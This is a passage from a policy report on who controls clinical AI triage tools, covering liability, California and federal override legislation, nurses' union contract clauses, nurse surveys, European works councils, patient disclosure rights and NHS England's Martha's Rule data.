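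Health care providers remain the liable party in most US states when they use an AI tool, according to Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). The liable provider can be the hospital as well as the individual clinician.

In October 2026, the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, proposed dividing responsibility between doctors, developers and the organisations that use the tools. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) summarises its argument that doctors shouldn't be expected to stand between AI and patient harm when they don't control much of the AI's development and use. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the proposal also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which decide which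 party to a contract pays the other's legal losses. The proposal has no legal force, and doctors have an obvious interest in it, but its argument about control also applies to triage nurses, who usually have even less control than doctors over which software the hospital buys.

### What California's new law secures

California's AB 1979, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to "take reasonable steps" so that licensed clinicians can still use independent professional judgement when software informs their care (final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979*, 2026). The law covers AI systems that aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the "timing of care", which includes most machine-learned triage algorithms. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*.

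AB 1979 also bars these organisations from using AI to perform on its own a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals, or to guide unlicensed staff through one. A California hospital that wanted unlicensed call handlers to triage patients with AI would therefore need to check whether state law reserves triage for nurses or doctors.

In April, a stricter version of the bill would have required hospitals to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). By July, the wording had softened to "reasonable steps", and the board took a neutral position. The California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* (2026) records that the state's hospitals opposed the bill in May but became neutral after amendments.

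The law doesn't define "reasonable steps". A hospital that banned overrides outright would probably break the law, but it is less clear whether a call-time target or a low performance score would violate it. Enforcement is also limited. Doctors who violate the law answer to the state's medical boards, and a licensing board can seek a court order if the violation amounts to practising without a licence. The new section does not prohibit retaliation, so a nurse whose employer punishes her for an override would have to rely on other laws or her union contract.

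### What the vetoed bill would have added

AB 2575, which Newsom vetoed the same day, dealt with what happens after a clinician decides. GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) gives the text that both houses passed, which had two main parts.

The first would have barred an employer from retaliating against a worker "based solely on" overriding the software or relying on it. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's procedures, except any rule requiring them to accept the software's output. They could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner, who could have investigated, issued a citation and gone to court.

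The second part of AB 2575 would have barred developers and hospitals sued by patients from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the software was a "superseding cause", a later event that ends the earlier party's liability. Suppose a court would put 70% of the blame for an injury on the vendor and 30% on a nurse who missed the error. A successful superseding-cause defence would free the vendor from all liability. Under the bill, the vendor could still have argued that the nurse was 30% to blame, but not that her mistake ended its liability for the other 70%.

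Supporters, including National Nurses United (2026), the country's largest nurses' union, wanted both parts of the bill. The union said the bill would stop companies from scapegoating health care workers for harm the companies' systems cause. Opponents focused on discipline. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter for a coalition that included doctors, hospitals and insurers, argues that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override software without review. The coalition feared that a hospital could become liable for correcting a clinician's mistake through peer review or discipline.

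The objection applied more strongly to earlier drafts. In April, a committee of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists, noted that the wording might shield employees from professional accountability. Lawmakers then added the word "solely" and the duty to meet the standard of care. Under the final text, a hospital could still have disciplined a nurse whose override was incompetent.

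The amendments also weakened workers' protection. If a Kaiser nurse overrode the software on a 25-minute call, her employer could say it had marked her down partly for not following call procedures. The override would then not be the sole reason for marking her down, and she would have to show that the other reason was a pretext.

According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a commentary by Azra Bihorac, Newsom objected in his veto message that judging such disputes would require the Labor Commissioner to decide questions about clinical standards beyond that office's expertise. The bill tried to avoid this by stating that the commissioner did not have to rule on whether a worker had met the standard of care. But if a hospital claimed it had punished a nurse for poor care rather than for the override, the commissioner would still have had to form some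 view of whether the claim was credible. The problem looks fixable, since a panel of clinicians could have advised on such cases.

Bihorac notes that the message does not mention the liability clause, so Newsom's view of it is unknown. Lawmakers had already removed another useful provision from the June version (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2026). It would have let clinicians request a list of all the decision software their hospital uses, with a summary of how each tool works and its known risks. Without such a list, a nurse may not know that an algorithm set a patient's priority.

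### The federal Right to Override Act

Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a broader bill, S. 2997, on 9 October 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025) would require employers to allow timely overrides, train staff on when and how to override, and collect staff feedback on the software. The bill went to the Senate's health committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

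Its protection against punishment is stronger than AB 2575's. It covers bad reviews, worse schedules and lost promotions as well as dismissal, and it does not require the override to be the sole reason. For complaints to the Department of Labor, it uses the rules of proof from aviation whistleblower law. The nurse would have to show only that the override contributed to the punishment, and the employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. She could also sue, with damages of $5,000 to $20,000 for each violation in addition to her losses.

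Each employer that uses such software would also need an oversight committee, with at least as many non-managers as managers and with members from any union representing the clinicians. The committee would meet at least every three months to review how the employer's policies were working and suggest improvements. The employer would have to consider the committee's findings, but the committee could not suspend a tool.

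| | AB 1979 | AB 2575 | Right to Override Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force from January 2027 | Vetoed | Introduced in 2025 |
| Freedom to override | Reasonable steps to preserve independent judgement | State policy that workers may use their judgement | Employer must allow timely overrides |
| Punishment for an override | Not addressed | Banned if the override is the only reason | Banned |
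| Liability to patients | Not addressed | Failure to override would not end a developer's or hospital's liability | Clinicians remain open to malpractice claims |
| Staff role in oversight | None | None in the final version | Advisory committee with union members |

### Why someone has to count the overrides

An override corrects one patient's priority but leaves the software unchanged. Suppose a triage algorithm relies heavily on pulse and underestimates patients who take beta blockers, drugs that can keep the pulse low even during a serious infection. Each month it gives 50 of these patients too low a priority, and the department's 40 nurses notice and correct 30 of the errors. Most nurses notice one error at most, so they take it for a one-off. The other 20 patients wait too long, and the algorithm makes the same errors the next month.

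Overrides can hide the fault. If the hospital keeps only the final triage level, an audit will find 20 under-triaged patients instead of 50, because nurses corrected the other 30, and the software will look much safer than it is. The hospital therefore has to store the software's recommendation and the nurse's decision separately, with a brief reason for any change. If 24 of the 30 reasons mention beta blockers, the tool's clinical owner can find the pattern within a month and then check the patients whose level nobody changed. That check is essential because the override rate alone is ambiguous.

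The count of overrides will be too low if nurses think managers will use it against them. The Right to Override Act would ban employers from sharing override data about individual clinicians, or about groups small enough to identify them, with exceptions for matters such as malpractice cases. Employers could still review how well the software performs. A hospital could adopt the same rule without waiting for Congress by reporting overrides by tool and patient type, not by nurse.

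Someone with the power to act also has to see the results, as in Michigan, where nurses' reports led the hospital to pause its sepsis alerts.

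## What power do unions have over triage algorithms?

Unions can sometimes delay a triage algorithm or attach conditions to its use, but they can rarely stop one that is already running. The AI clauses in recent American nurses' contracts mostly require hospitals to consult nurses or respect their clinical judgement. The union at Mission Hospital in North Carolina says its clause goes further and requires the union's approval.

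A union still has advantages over a nurse acting alone. It can combine reports from many nurses who have each noticed one error, and managers can't lawfully refuse a meeting that the contract guarantees.

### What a union can do, and how quickly

American employers must bargain with a recognised union over pay, hours and working conditions. But *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) notes that employers typically regard the choice of technology as their own decision. A union that wants a say in whether an employer adopts a triage algorithm therefore usually has to win that right in a contract.

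Bargaining can be quick once it starts. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh began talks in September 2026 (Goldstein, 2026, *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*). On 15 October they voted 99% in favour of authorising a strike, and on 26 October they ratified a contract. But the contract runs until October 2029, so if the hospital introduces a tool it doesn't cover, the nurses might wait nearly three years for their next good chance to bargain over it.

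Between contract negotiations, a union depends on the rights it has already won. A notice clause requires the hospital to announce a tool in advance, which delays the tool by the notice period at most. A joint committee of managers and staff can examine a tool and recommend changes. If the hospital breaks the contract, the union can file a grievance, a formal complaint that goes to an independent arbitrator if the two sides can't settle it.

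An arbitrator's decision is binding, but it can take years, and the hospital can normally continue the disputed practice in the meantime. Marcelo and Peltz (2026), in *New York nurses union wins 12% raise, AI safeguards*, mention a February 2026 award of nearly $400,000 to nurses at a New York children's hospital who had worked short-staffed in 2023 and 2024. The award came more than two years after the first of those shifts, and a vendor could update a sepsis model several times in that period.

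Strikes put more pressure on a hospital but are a poor way to deal with a single algorithm. Federal law requires ten days' notice of a strike at a private hospital, and many contracts forbid strikes while they are in force. In New York City, nearly 15,000 nurses at three hospital systems walked out on 12 January 2026. Those at Mount Sinai and Montefiore ratified new contracts on 11 February, and those at NewYork-Presbyterian ratified theirs last, after 41 days, according to WABC's *Last of NYC's striking nurses to head back to work* (2026). The nurses won AI safeguards, along with more staff and raises of more than 12% over three years. A triage algorithm would have kept running during the strike, and the temporary nurses the hospitals hired would have answered its alerts without knowing it well.

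Unions also campaign in public. *MGB nurses rally outside AI forum ahead of strike vote* (Kuchno, 2026) reports that nurses at Mass General Brigham rallied outside an AI event to call for investment in staff. In Pennsylvania, a nurses' union president testified in December 2025 for a state bill to regulate AI in health care, according to PASNAP's *Patient Advocacy*. A campaign can embarrass a hospital within days, but the hospital doesn't have to respond, and passing a new law can take years.

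| Instrument | Can it delay a new tool? | Can it stop one already running? | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Yes, if the hospital agrees | Yes, if the hospital agrees | Weeks or months, but often only every three years |
| Notice or consultation | Yes, for the period in the contract | No | Set by the contract |
| Joint committee | Only by persuading managers, unless it has a vote | The same | Depends on when it meets |
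| Grievance and arbitration | Sometimes, if the contract requires review first | Yes, if the tool breaks the contract and the arbitrator orders it | Months or years |
| Strike | Yes, as part of a settlement | Yes, as part of a settlement | Ten days' notice, then often weeks |
| Public campaign | Only through pressure | Only through pressure | No fixed time |

None of these powers works fast enough to deal with a fault at 2am on a Saturday. But a union could bargain in advance for a rule that lets the senior nurse on duty pause the alerts.

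### What the contracts say

If a hospital wants to start using a sepsis alert, it must notify a union that has a right to information. With a right of review, nurses can examine the alert first and object, but the hospital can go ahead anyway. If the contract requires consent, the hospital can't start until the union agrees. A full veto would also let the union stop the hospital from using the alert later, for example after nurses found that it missed patients.

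Mission's 2024 contract seems to require union consent. In Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts*, National Nurses United says the contract ensures that the hospital won't use AI without union approval. The hospital did not comment. In October 2024, the union used weaker words about new contracts at 17 hospitals belonging to HCA Healthcare, which also owns Mission. It says in Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses secure AI protections from HCA* that nurses will "have a say in the implementation of new technology", which could mean anything from a meeting to a vote.

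At Northwell's South Shore University Hospital on Long Island, nurses won the right to review AI before the hospital introduces it. Pat Kane, executive director of the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), calls this a first for a nurses' union contract in the state. Nurses can use the review to ask for the results of a silent run or to point out that nobody has time to answer the alerts, but the right to review doesn't by itself let them refuse the tool.

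The most detailed contract wording comes from Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx. Jacobin's *Bronx Hospital Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Their Jobs* (2026) quotes two clauses. If AI "causes a diminishment" in staffing or undermines nurses' ability to care for patients, the first clause requires Montefiore to meet with the union to "avoid those impacts". The second bars Montefiore from requiring nurses to use AI that would "conflict with or override the reasonable clinical decision making" of staff the contract covers.

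| Hospital | What the clause provides | Kind of power | Does it cover triage tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission (2024) | No AI without union approval, according to the union | Consent | Probably, if the tool counts as AI |
| Northwell South Shore | Nurses review AI before its introduction | Review | Probably, if the tool counts as AI |
| Montefiore (2026) | A meeting about harmful effects, and no compulsory AI that overrides clinical judgement | Consultation, plus protection for overrides | Yes, if the tool counts as AI and affects care or judgement |
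| Mount Sinai and NewYork-Presbyterian (2026) | AI safeguards, with no wording in the news reports | Unclear | Unclear |
| Allegheny General (2026) | An agreement to protect staffing ratios and clinical judgement | Unclear | Probably, where a tool affects clinical judgement |

Montefiore's second clause would help the triage nurse who thinks the 70-year-old man is sicker than his level 3 suggests. If her manager ordered her to accept the software's level, the union could file a grievance. California's vetoed bill would have provided similar protection by law. But the clause restricts only what managers may order, so Montefiore could keep using a poor tool for every patient as long as nurses were free to disagree with it. An arbitrator might also have to decide whether a nurse's decision was "reasonable".

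The clause protects even less when software, such as an AI voice agent, handles an entire triage call, because no nurse makes a decision that the software could override. The union would then have to rely on the first clause and show that the software reduced staffing or undermined care.

A union's power under its contract also depends on how the contract defines AI. Many triage tools follow fixed rules, including the sepsis alert in the Saudi trial and the decision trees behind NHS 111. A hospital could argue that these tools aren't AI, though they can miss patients just as a machine-learned model can. A contract would be safer if it covered any software that scores or sorts patients by urgency.

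### A test of enforcement at Montefiore

Montefiore's clauses were first tested within months, in a dispute over the jobs of 12 utilisation review nurses. The nurses checked whether care was medically necessary and made the case for insurers to pay for it. They did not triage patients, but the same contract would apply to a triage tool.

In Prism's *New York City nurses say AI is replacing them* (2026), Marilyn Shuler, one of the 12 nurses laid off at Montefiore, says that when they returned from the strike they had to use software from a company called Datavant to send information to insurers. They assumed it was there to clear the backlog, but managers told them to keep using it when the number of cases returned to normal. On 6 May, a union representative told them that the hospital planned to eliminate their jobs. Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* reports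 that letters giving 45 days' notice followed on 28 May.

The union filed a grievance, arguing that Montefiore had not met with it to discuss the change. On 1 July, it held an online town hall with local politicians. NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026) lists Shuler's demands to stop the layoffs, have a licensed nurse do the final review, use AI only as support, and talk to the nurses who did the work. A city council member asked Montefiore to stop the 45-day clock, but the layoffs went ahead. Other contract terms let the nurses use their seniority to apply for other posts at the hospital, though some chose to retire.

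Montefiore calls the union's account "inaccurate and misleading" and denies that the software replaced the nurses. A spokesperson described Datavant's product as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork. One nurse told Bronx Times that managers had said it was not AI, although Datavant calls it an AI platform on its website. According to Jacobin, Montefiore's executives say they don't know exactly which technology Datavant uses for the work, so the AI clause may not apply.

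If an arbitrator accepted that argument, a hospital could weaken its AI clause by outsourcing work and not asking how the contractor does it. A union can prevent this by requiring the hospital, before it signs with a supplier, to find out what the supplier's software does. Hospitals need that information anyway to test a triage tool.

The union has since filed a second grievance because it suspects managers are doing some of the work Datavant was supposed to take over. Jacobin reported no decision on either grievance in December, five months after the jobs ended. Even if the union wins, the clause only requires Montefiore to meet and try to avoid the harm. An arbitrator could order that meeting but might not order the hospital to stop using the software.

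A similar dispute over triage would probably move just as slowly. If nurses complained that a new tool was under-triaging patients, the hospital could deny that the tool was AI or that it had caused the problem, while the tool kept scoring patients. The union would be in a stronger position if its contract required the hospital to switch the tool to silent mode until the dispute was settled.

### A joint committee at Kaiser Permanente

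Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 Kaiser workers, tried to avoid such disputes by negotiating an agreement in 2025 to involve staff in decisions about AI. Kochan and colleagues observed the talks, in which 17 representatives from each side met six times between May and August, for two to three days each time.

The agreement creates a task force of five union and five management members. The task force covers projects that affect at least two of Kaiser's regional markets, though it can agree to look at other large projects. Managers will share plans with the task force, which can recommend changes to how Kaiser develops and introduces a tool but can't block or suspend the tool. The agreement also asks more than 3,500 existing teams of frontline staff and managers to suggest uses for AI.

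In the talks, union representatives and some Kaiser managers disagreed about when staff should become involved. The union representatives wanted to help define the problem before anyone chose a product. Some managers thought the earliest realistic stage was planning the introduction, because Kaiser's buying decisions are scattered across the organisation and some are confidential. One manager also worried that a promise to involve staff from "inception" would cause many grievances, since it is hard to say when an idea begins. If managers have already signed the contract for a triage algorithm by the time they plan its introduction, unions can influence only how staff use it.

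Managers and union representatives also discussed the right to override the software. Managers argued that licensed clinicians' legal responsibility for their decisions already protects this right. Union representatives asked about experienced staff without a licence. Call handlers in many triage services have no clinical licence, so this gap could affect patients. Under the final text, AI shall complement clinical judgement with human evaluation and "the ability to intervene, as appropriate". This is vaguer than Montefiore's clause and would be harder for a union to enforce.

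The unions also asked for an inventory of the AI tools Kaiser uses, and managers said this might not be feasible. If Kaiser can't list its own tools, the task force and any auditors will struggle to tell which ones need review.

Kochan and colleagues regard the agreement as a breakthrough, but they are not entirely detached. Kochan had presented ideas to both sides before the talks, and Kaiser and the unions could comment on a draft of the study. The study describes how the parties reached the agreement but does not assess whether it improved any tool. The pay talks that followed were the most bitter in the partnership's 29 years, which may make it harder for the task force to work.

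### What nurses report about the software

National Nurses United bases part of its case on a survey of more than 2,300 nurses from January to March 2024. Firth reports in *Nurses Don't Trust Employers To Safely Implement AI Tools* that 60% disagreed that they trusted their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. Half said their employer used software to estimate how ill patients were and how much nursing they needed. Of those, 69% said the software's results conflicted with their own assessments.

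The finding closest to triage concerns software that predicts patients' outcomes, complications or needs on discharge. Of the nurses whose hospitals used it, 40% said they couldn't change a score to reflect their own judgement. A nurse who can't edit a low score may still be able to call a doctor, but the next nurse to open the record will see only the low score.

Some of the survey's percentages describe small groups. Among nurses who received computer-generated reports at patient handoffs, 48% said the reports did not match their own assessments. Only 12% of respondents had seen such reports, so the 48% is roughly 130 nurses, or 6% of the whole sample. Healthcare Brew mistakenly presents the 48% as a share of everyone surveyed.

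The union surveyed its own members, and nurses with complaints may have been more likely to respond, so the results can't show how common these problems are in American hospitals. They also don't show who was right when nurses and software disagreed. In the KATE study, reviewers changed the triage level the nurse had assigned more often than they kept it. The survey is better evidence that many nurses distrust these tools and can't correct them. That should worry a hospital even if the tools are accurate, because staff may ignore alerts they don't trust.

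Wells and Park (2026) cover a wider range of tools in *AI Comes for Nursing*, written for AI Now, a research institute critical of large technology companies. They held focus groups with nurses, reviewed industry and news sources, and listed the AI a nurse might encounter in a working day. They argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible for an error. They also argue that checking whether a tool meets technical benchmarks is not enough, because the tool can change who does the work and who controls it.

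That argument applies to triage, where an accurate alert can still take nurses away from other patients. But Wells and Park studied three other kinds of tool in depth, for scheduling, patient monitoring and charting. They left out scores based on fixed criteria, such as the Modified Early Warning Score, which many wards use to detect deterioration. The study opens with a nurse who encounters at least eight kinds of AI in one night, but this nurse is a fictional composite of real experiences. Focus groups can reveal problems that managers have missed, but they can't show how often those problems occur or whether patients come to harm.

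### Jobs, patients and the cost of delay

Unions want to protect jobs as well as patients, and the two aims can conflict. Kane opposes remote nursing partly because companies hire low-paid nurses from states with few unions. National Nurses United wants hospitals to hire more nurses instead of using AI to cover shortages. A tool that let fewer nurses triage the same number of patients just as safely would still threaten members' jobs. A union with a right of consent could block the tool, or withhold consent to win concessions in a pay negotiation.

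Blocking a good tool would harm patients. If a union spent a year blocking an alert as effective as the one in the Saudi trial, patients would probably die as a result. Managers in the Kaiser talks similarly warned that delays could undermine care.

Unions reply that early involvement prevents worse delays later. Representatives at Kaiser described tools that managers had bought before asking staff, or had introduced without using the advice staff gave. Kochan and colleagues noticed that some of these stories surprised managers, few of whom worked close to patients. Mills Rodrigo (2026) writes in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* that National Nurses United also accepts that AI could help its members, though it is more critical of how hospitals use AI than most American unions are.

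Nurses also have good reason to say that they often see failures first. In Michigan, they reported problems before the sepsis alerts were paused. Jeff Breslin, a Michigan nurse and union official, told a briefing that he had entered a patient's room without a mask because an automated handover report had not warned him that the patient had COVID-19 (Firth). If he had spoken with the previous nurse, he could have asked. A manager looking at average accuracy would be unlikely to find that error.

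Joe-Ann Fergus, who heads the Massachusetts Nurses Association, told Prism that newer clinicians are already at risk of losing skills where hospitals have introduced AI in triage. She gave no figures, but the Polish colonoscopy study makes the concern plausible. If she is right, a union that insists on regular practice without the software also helps the hospital keep staff who can triage when the software is unavailable.

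To estimate roughly when a review is worth the delay, suppose a hospital has 50 critically ill patients a month. A working tool would help staff find 15 more of every 100 in time, so during a three-month review they would miss about 22.5 patients whom the tool would have helped them find in time. A faulty tool would make staff miss 5 more of every 100, or 60 patients if nobody noticed the fault for two years. A review that reliably caught the fault would be worthwhile if the chance of a fault were above about 27% (22.5 ÷ (22.5 + 60)).

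If nurses review the tool during its silent run, which the hospital should carry out anyway, the review adds no delay unless it finds a problem. Nurses' early knowledge of failures is therefore a strong argument for giving them the right to review the tool, access to the test results and a quick way to report faults. It is a weaker argument for requiring their consent, because a nurse who can spot faults early may be no better than anyone else at judging whether the tool helps patients overall.

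### Works councils and doctors' unions in Europe

Many European workers have a right to be consulted even without a clause in their contract. Kochan and colleagues mention Norway, Finland, Germany and Spain, where unions have negotiated national or industry-wide agreements on AI. Workers there can also form works councils, elected bodies that employers must consult before introducing new technology.

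In Germany, the Works Constitution Act requires an employer to get the works council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. A triage algorithm that records which nurse answered each alert, and how quickly, would probably count. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. A labour court can order an employer to stop using a system it introduced without the council's agreement or a board decision.

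This power to halt a tool may be stronger than any in the American contracts above, but its purpose is to protect employees from surveillance. A council could delay an accurate sepsis alert that logs nurses' response times, but it would have no similar right over an inaccurate alert that recorded nothing about staff. A hospital could resolve the council's objection by keeping individual nurses' response times out of its reports. The Works Constitution Act also doesn't apply to public and church-run hospitals, whose staff have separate representative bodies under other rules.

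Doctors' unions can challenge how patients reach triage as well as the software that sorts their requests. From October 2025, general practices in England had to keep their online forms open for non-urgent requests from 8am to 6.30pm on working days. The British Medical Association, the main union for UK doctors, entered a formal dispute with the government over the change, arguing that patients would submit urgent problems through the forms and that practices lacked the safeguards and staff to find them in time. The change took effect anyway. The concern would apply even if an accurate algorithm sorted the requests, because someone would still have to respond to the urgent ones.

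## What say do patients have?

Patients can rarely stop a triage algorithm, and many don't know that one is in use. Their most useful power is probably the right to demand that an individual patient be reassessed. England is giving that right to hospital patients and their families, who can use it without knowing whether software was involved.

Suppose the 70-year-old man from earlier is waiting at level 3 and getting worse. A nurse asked him some questions and sent him back to his seat. He doesn't know that software recommended his level, or that level 2 was a possibility. Michigan's nurses could tell that something was wrong with the sepsis alerts because they received so many. A patient knows only his own wait, and can't tell whether it was caused by a bad score, a nurse's mistake or a busy night.

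### Being told

In June 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 US adults whether their health care providers had ever used AI in their care. According to Ashoo (2026), in *Disclosure Without Control*, 16% said yes, 37% thought not and 46% didn't know. Ashoo, a doctor, compares this with an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of doctors reported using AI in their practices. This comparison overstates the gap, because the 81% includes 9% who weren't sure which kinds of AI their practices used, and doctors may use AI for only some of their patients. Still, "don't know" is probably the most accurate answer most patients could give.

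Pew's headline on the results was that Americans want transparency when AI is used in their health care. That general wish doesn't establish what a triage nurse should tell someone with chest pain, or whether the patient could use the information.

No comprehensive federal law covers AI in American health care, so the duty to tell patients about its use depends on the state. In the first seven months of 2026, 22 states enacted 33 laws on health care AI (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*). Texas, which has gone further than most on disclosure, has required providers since January 2026 to tell patients when they use AI in diagnosis or treatment. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), providers must give this notice before or during the encounter or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible. The notice is meant to let patients make informed decisions,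 such as whether to go to a different provider.

This fits a planned appointment much better than an emergency department. The man with suspected sepsis may get his notice after triage is over, and he is too ill to try another hospital. It is also unclear whether the Texas rule covers him. A tool that only sets the order in which patients are seen arguably neither diagnoses nor treats anyone, though a patient's lawyer could answer that the timing of treatment is part of treatment. California's AB 1979 avoids this argument by naming the "timing of care", but it protects clinicians' judgement.

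A notice could still be useful if it were specific. The man would learn nothing about his own case from a line on an admission form saying that AI may be used. A nurse could instead tell him that the computer suggested level 3, that she agreed, and that he should come back to the desk at once if his breathing gets worse.

### Asking for an explanation

Patients can't usually judge a model, but they can often correct the facts it used. If the man learned that his score was based on him taking no regular medicines, he could point out that he takes beta blockers, which may be keeping his pulse down. A list of the main inputs would be enough for that. An account of how the model weighs them would help him less, and explanations of biased predictions did not help even the clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. The European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation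 of some decisions, but patients must know about a decision before they can ask for the reasons.

The same argument applies to chatbots that read medical records. *If AI Reads Your Medical Record, It Should Show Its Work* (Austria, 2026) argues that patients should decide which records a chatbot can read, and that the chatbot should disclose what it based an answer on. ChatGPT Health can now offer suggestions without a new question from the user, and these can sound complete even when the underlying records are not. A patient who could see that the chatbot had no record of last year's blood clot would know to mention it.

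### Opting out and asking for a human

*Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026), an article in the Michigan Law Review, argues that patients have a right to know when AI meaningfully contributes to a medical judgement, much as they do when a trainee takes part or another surgeon steps in. However, its proposed rule would not give patients a veto over the AI or a separate pathway staffed only by humans.

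How much harm an opt-out would do depends on the tool. If the software only advises the triage nurse, she could ignore it for one patient with almost no harm to anyone else. She would still assess that patient with the Emergency Severity Index, which is itself an algorithm. Opting out of a ward alert would mostly hurt the patient, who would lose a warning and gain nothing unless a nurse checked on him more often.

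A tool that ranks the whole waiting room is harder to opt out of, because a patient without a score still needs a place in the queue. Putting him first makes sicker people wait, but he shouldn't be sent to the back for opting out. A nurse would have to decide his place, which is manageable for one patient but not for a third of the patients in a crowded department.

Patients who use a triage tool at home can ignore its advice, and many seem to. Alamoudi and colleagues describe an American study of a COVID-19 self-triage tool in which 53% of patients the tool rated as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have found care elsewhere or recovered. Ignoring the tool protects patients when it is wrong, but they usually have less information than a nurse for judging whether it is wrong.

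Asking for a human matters most on the phone, where an AI voice agent may handle the whole call. The law firm Reed Smith expects Texas authorities to require a clear notice that the caller is dealing with AI. Since January 2025, California's AB 3030 has required providers to tell patients how to reach a person when generative AI produces a message about their clinical information and no licensed clinician has reviewed it. The law doesn't limit how long patients may then have to wait.

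That wait can grow very quickly. Suppose a voice agent passes six calls an hour to a single nurse, who spends an average of eight minutes on each, so she is busy 80% of the time. If calls arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait:

share of time busy × average call length ÷ share of time free = 0.8 × 8 ÷ 0.2 = 32 minutes

If one more caller an hour insists on speaking to the nurse, she is busy 93% of the time and the average wait rises to 112 minutes. The increase would be smaller on a real line, because some callers would hang up and the nurse would hurry. But a right to speak to a human still requires extra nurses. Without them, callers who insist will delay the others, including people who are too ill to argue or who speak little English.

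### Martha's Rule

Martha Mills was 13 when she died in 2021. She had injured her pancreas falling off her bike and developed sepsis in hospital, where staff did not respond to her family's concerns that she was getting worse. A coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if staff had moved her to intensive care earlier, according to NHS England (2025). Her parents campaigned for a right to a second opinion, and in May 2024 NHS England announced Martha's Rule, starting with 143 hospital sites.

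The rule has three parts. Staff ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Any member of staff can ask a different team to review a patient if no one is responding to the patient's deterioration. Patients, families and carers can request the same review themselves by calling a number the hospital advertises.

A caller only needs to be worried that the patient is getting worse and that nobody is acting on it. They don't have to know that a triage algorithm exists or show that it is wrong, requirements that are the main obstacle to using every other power patients have.

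Patients, families and staff had made more than 19,000 calls by the end of July 2026, and that month's 1,678 were the most so far, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026). The most recent detailed figures, in NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026), run from September 2024 to March 2026:

| Who called | Calls | Calls about acute deterioration | Share |
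|---|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |
| Total | 13,481 | 4,336 | 32% |

Of the 4,336 calls about deterioration, 574 led to a transfer, for example to intensive care or a specialist ward. Another 1,930 led to a different change in treatment, such as antibiotics, fluids or a scan. The remaining 1,832 led only to advice. Just under one call in five changed the treatment of a patient who was deteriorating.

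Families' calls compare quite well with software alerts. In the tests of Epic's second sepsis model described earlier, 13% to 26% of alerts were correct at about 60% sensitivity. The comparison is loose because deterioration is a broader target than sepsis. Over a third of the other calls raised a clinical concern, such as a delayed test or a problem with medication.

The figures on early warning scores are the most relevant to algorithms. These scores are calculated by fixed rules that turn pulse, temperature and other vital signs into a measure of urgency, so they are triage algorithms too. From June 2025 to March 2026, staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about deterioration. In 1,816 of these cases (81%), the score was too low to trigger a review. The calls, made by patients, families and worried staff, still led to a transfer or another change in treatment for 1,248 of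 those 1,816 patients.

Early warning scores may miss far fewer than 81% of deteriorating patients. Suppose 1,000 patients deteriorate, the score triggers a review for 900 of them, and staff respond to all but 20 of those reviews. If families call about those 20 patients and about 80 of the 100 whom the score missed, 80% of the calls will concern patients with low scores, although the score missed only 10% of deteriorating patients. NHS England warns against using its data to compare methods of escalation. The figures also do not show how many patients would have died without a call, since staff might have noticed some of them an hour later. A three-year national study of how hospitals are using the rule began in July 2026.

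Few patients use the rule. There were 1,180 calls in March 2026, or roughly one for every 1,270 hospital admissions, based on about 1.5 million admissions a month nationally. The rule also works best for patients who have someone with them. Families and carers make 72% of the calls, and a confused patient with no visitors may never make one. Children up to 15 account for a smaller share of the deterioration calls than of hospital care.

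In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), an anonymous critical care nurse describes a hospital that had run a similar phone line for six years. It typically received five to ten calls a month, mostly from people genuinely worried about a patient. As more people have heard of Martha's Rule, more have called about complaints and waiting times. The nurse wants the NHS to set clearer expectations and give people somewhere else to take those concerns.

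Waiting times and deterioration will be harder to separate in emergency departments, where the NHS plans to introduce the rule by March 2028. Under-triage does much of its harm in waiting rooms, so this extension matters more for triage algorithms than anything the rule has covered so far. A pilot at seven NHS trusts between September 2025 and March 2026 produced only 69 calls, or one to two per trust each month. Some led to urgent surgery or intensive care, and the trusts did not need extra clinical staff. If the 70-year-old man's daughter could make such a call, another team would examine him, whatever the software had recommended.

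A call, like a nurse's override, corrects only one patient's care. But hospitals already record whether the early warning score would have triggered a review, so they have a list of patients whom the score missed and someone else found. Sending those cases to the governance committee would take little work. NHS England's figures don't show whether any hospital does this, or whether a call has ever led a hospital to change or suspend an algorithm.

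### Complaints, inquests and lawsuits

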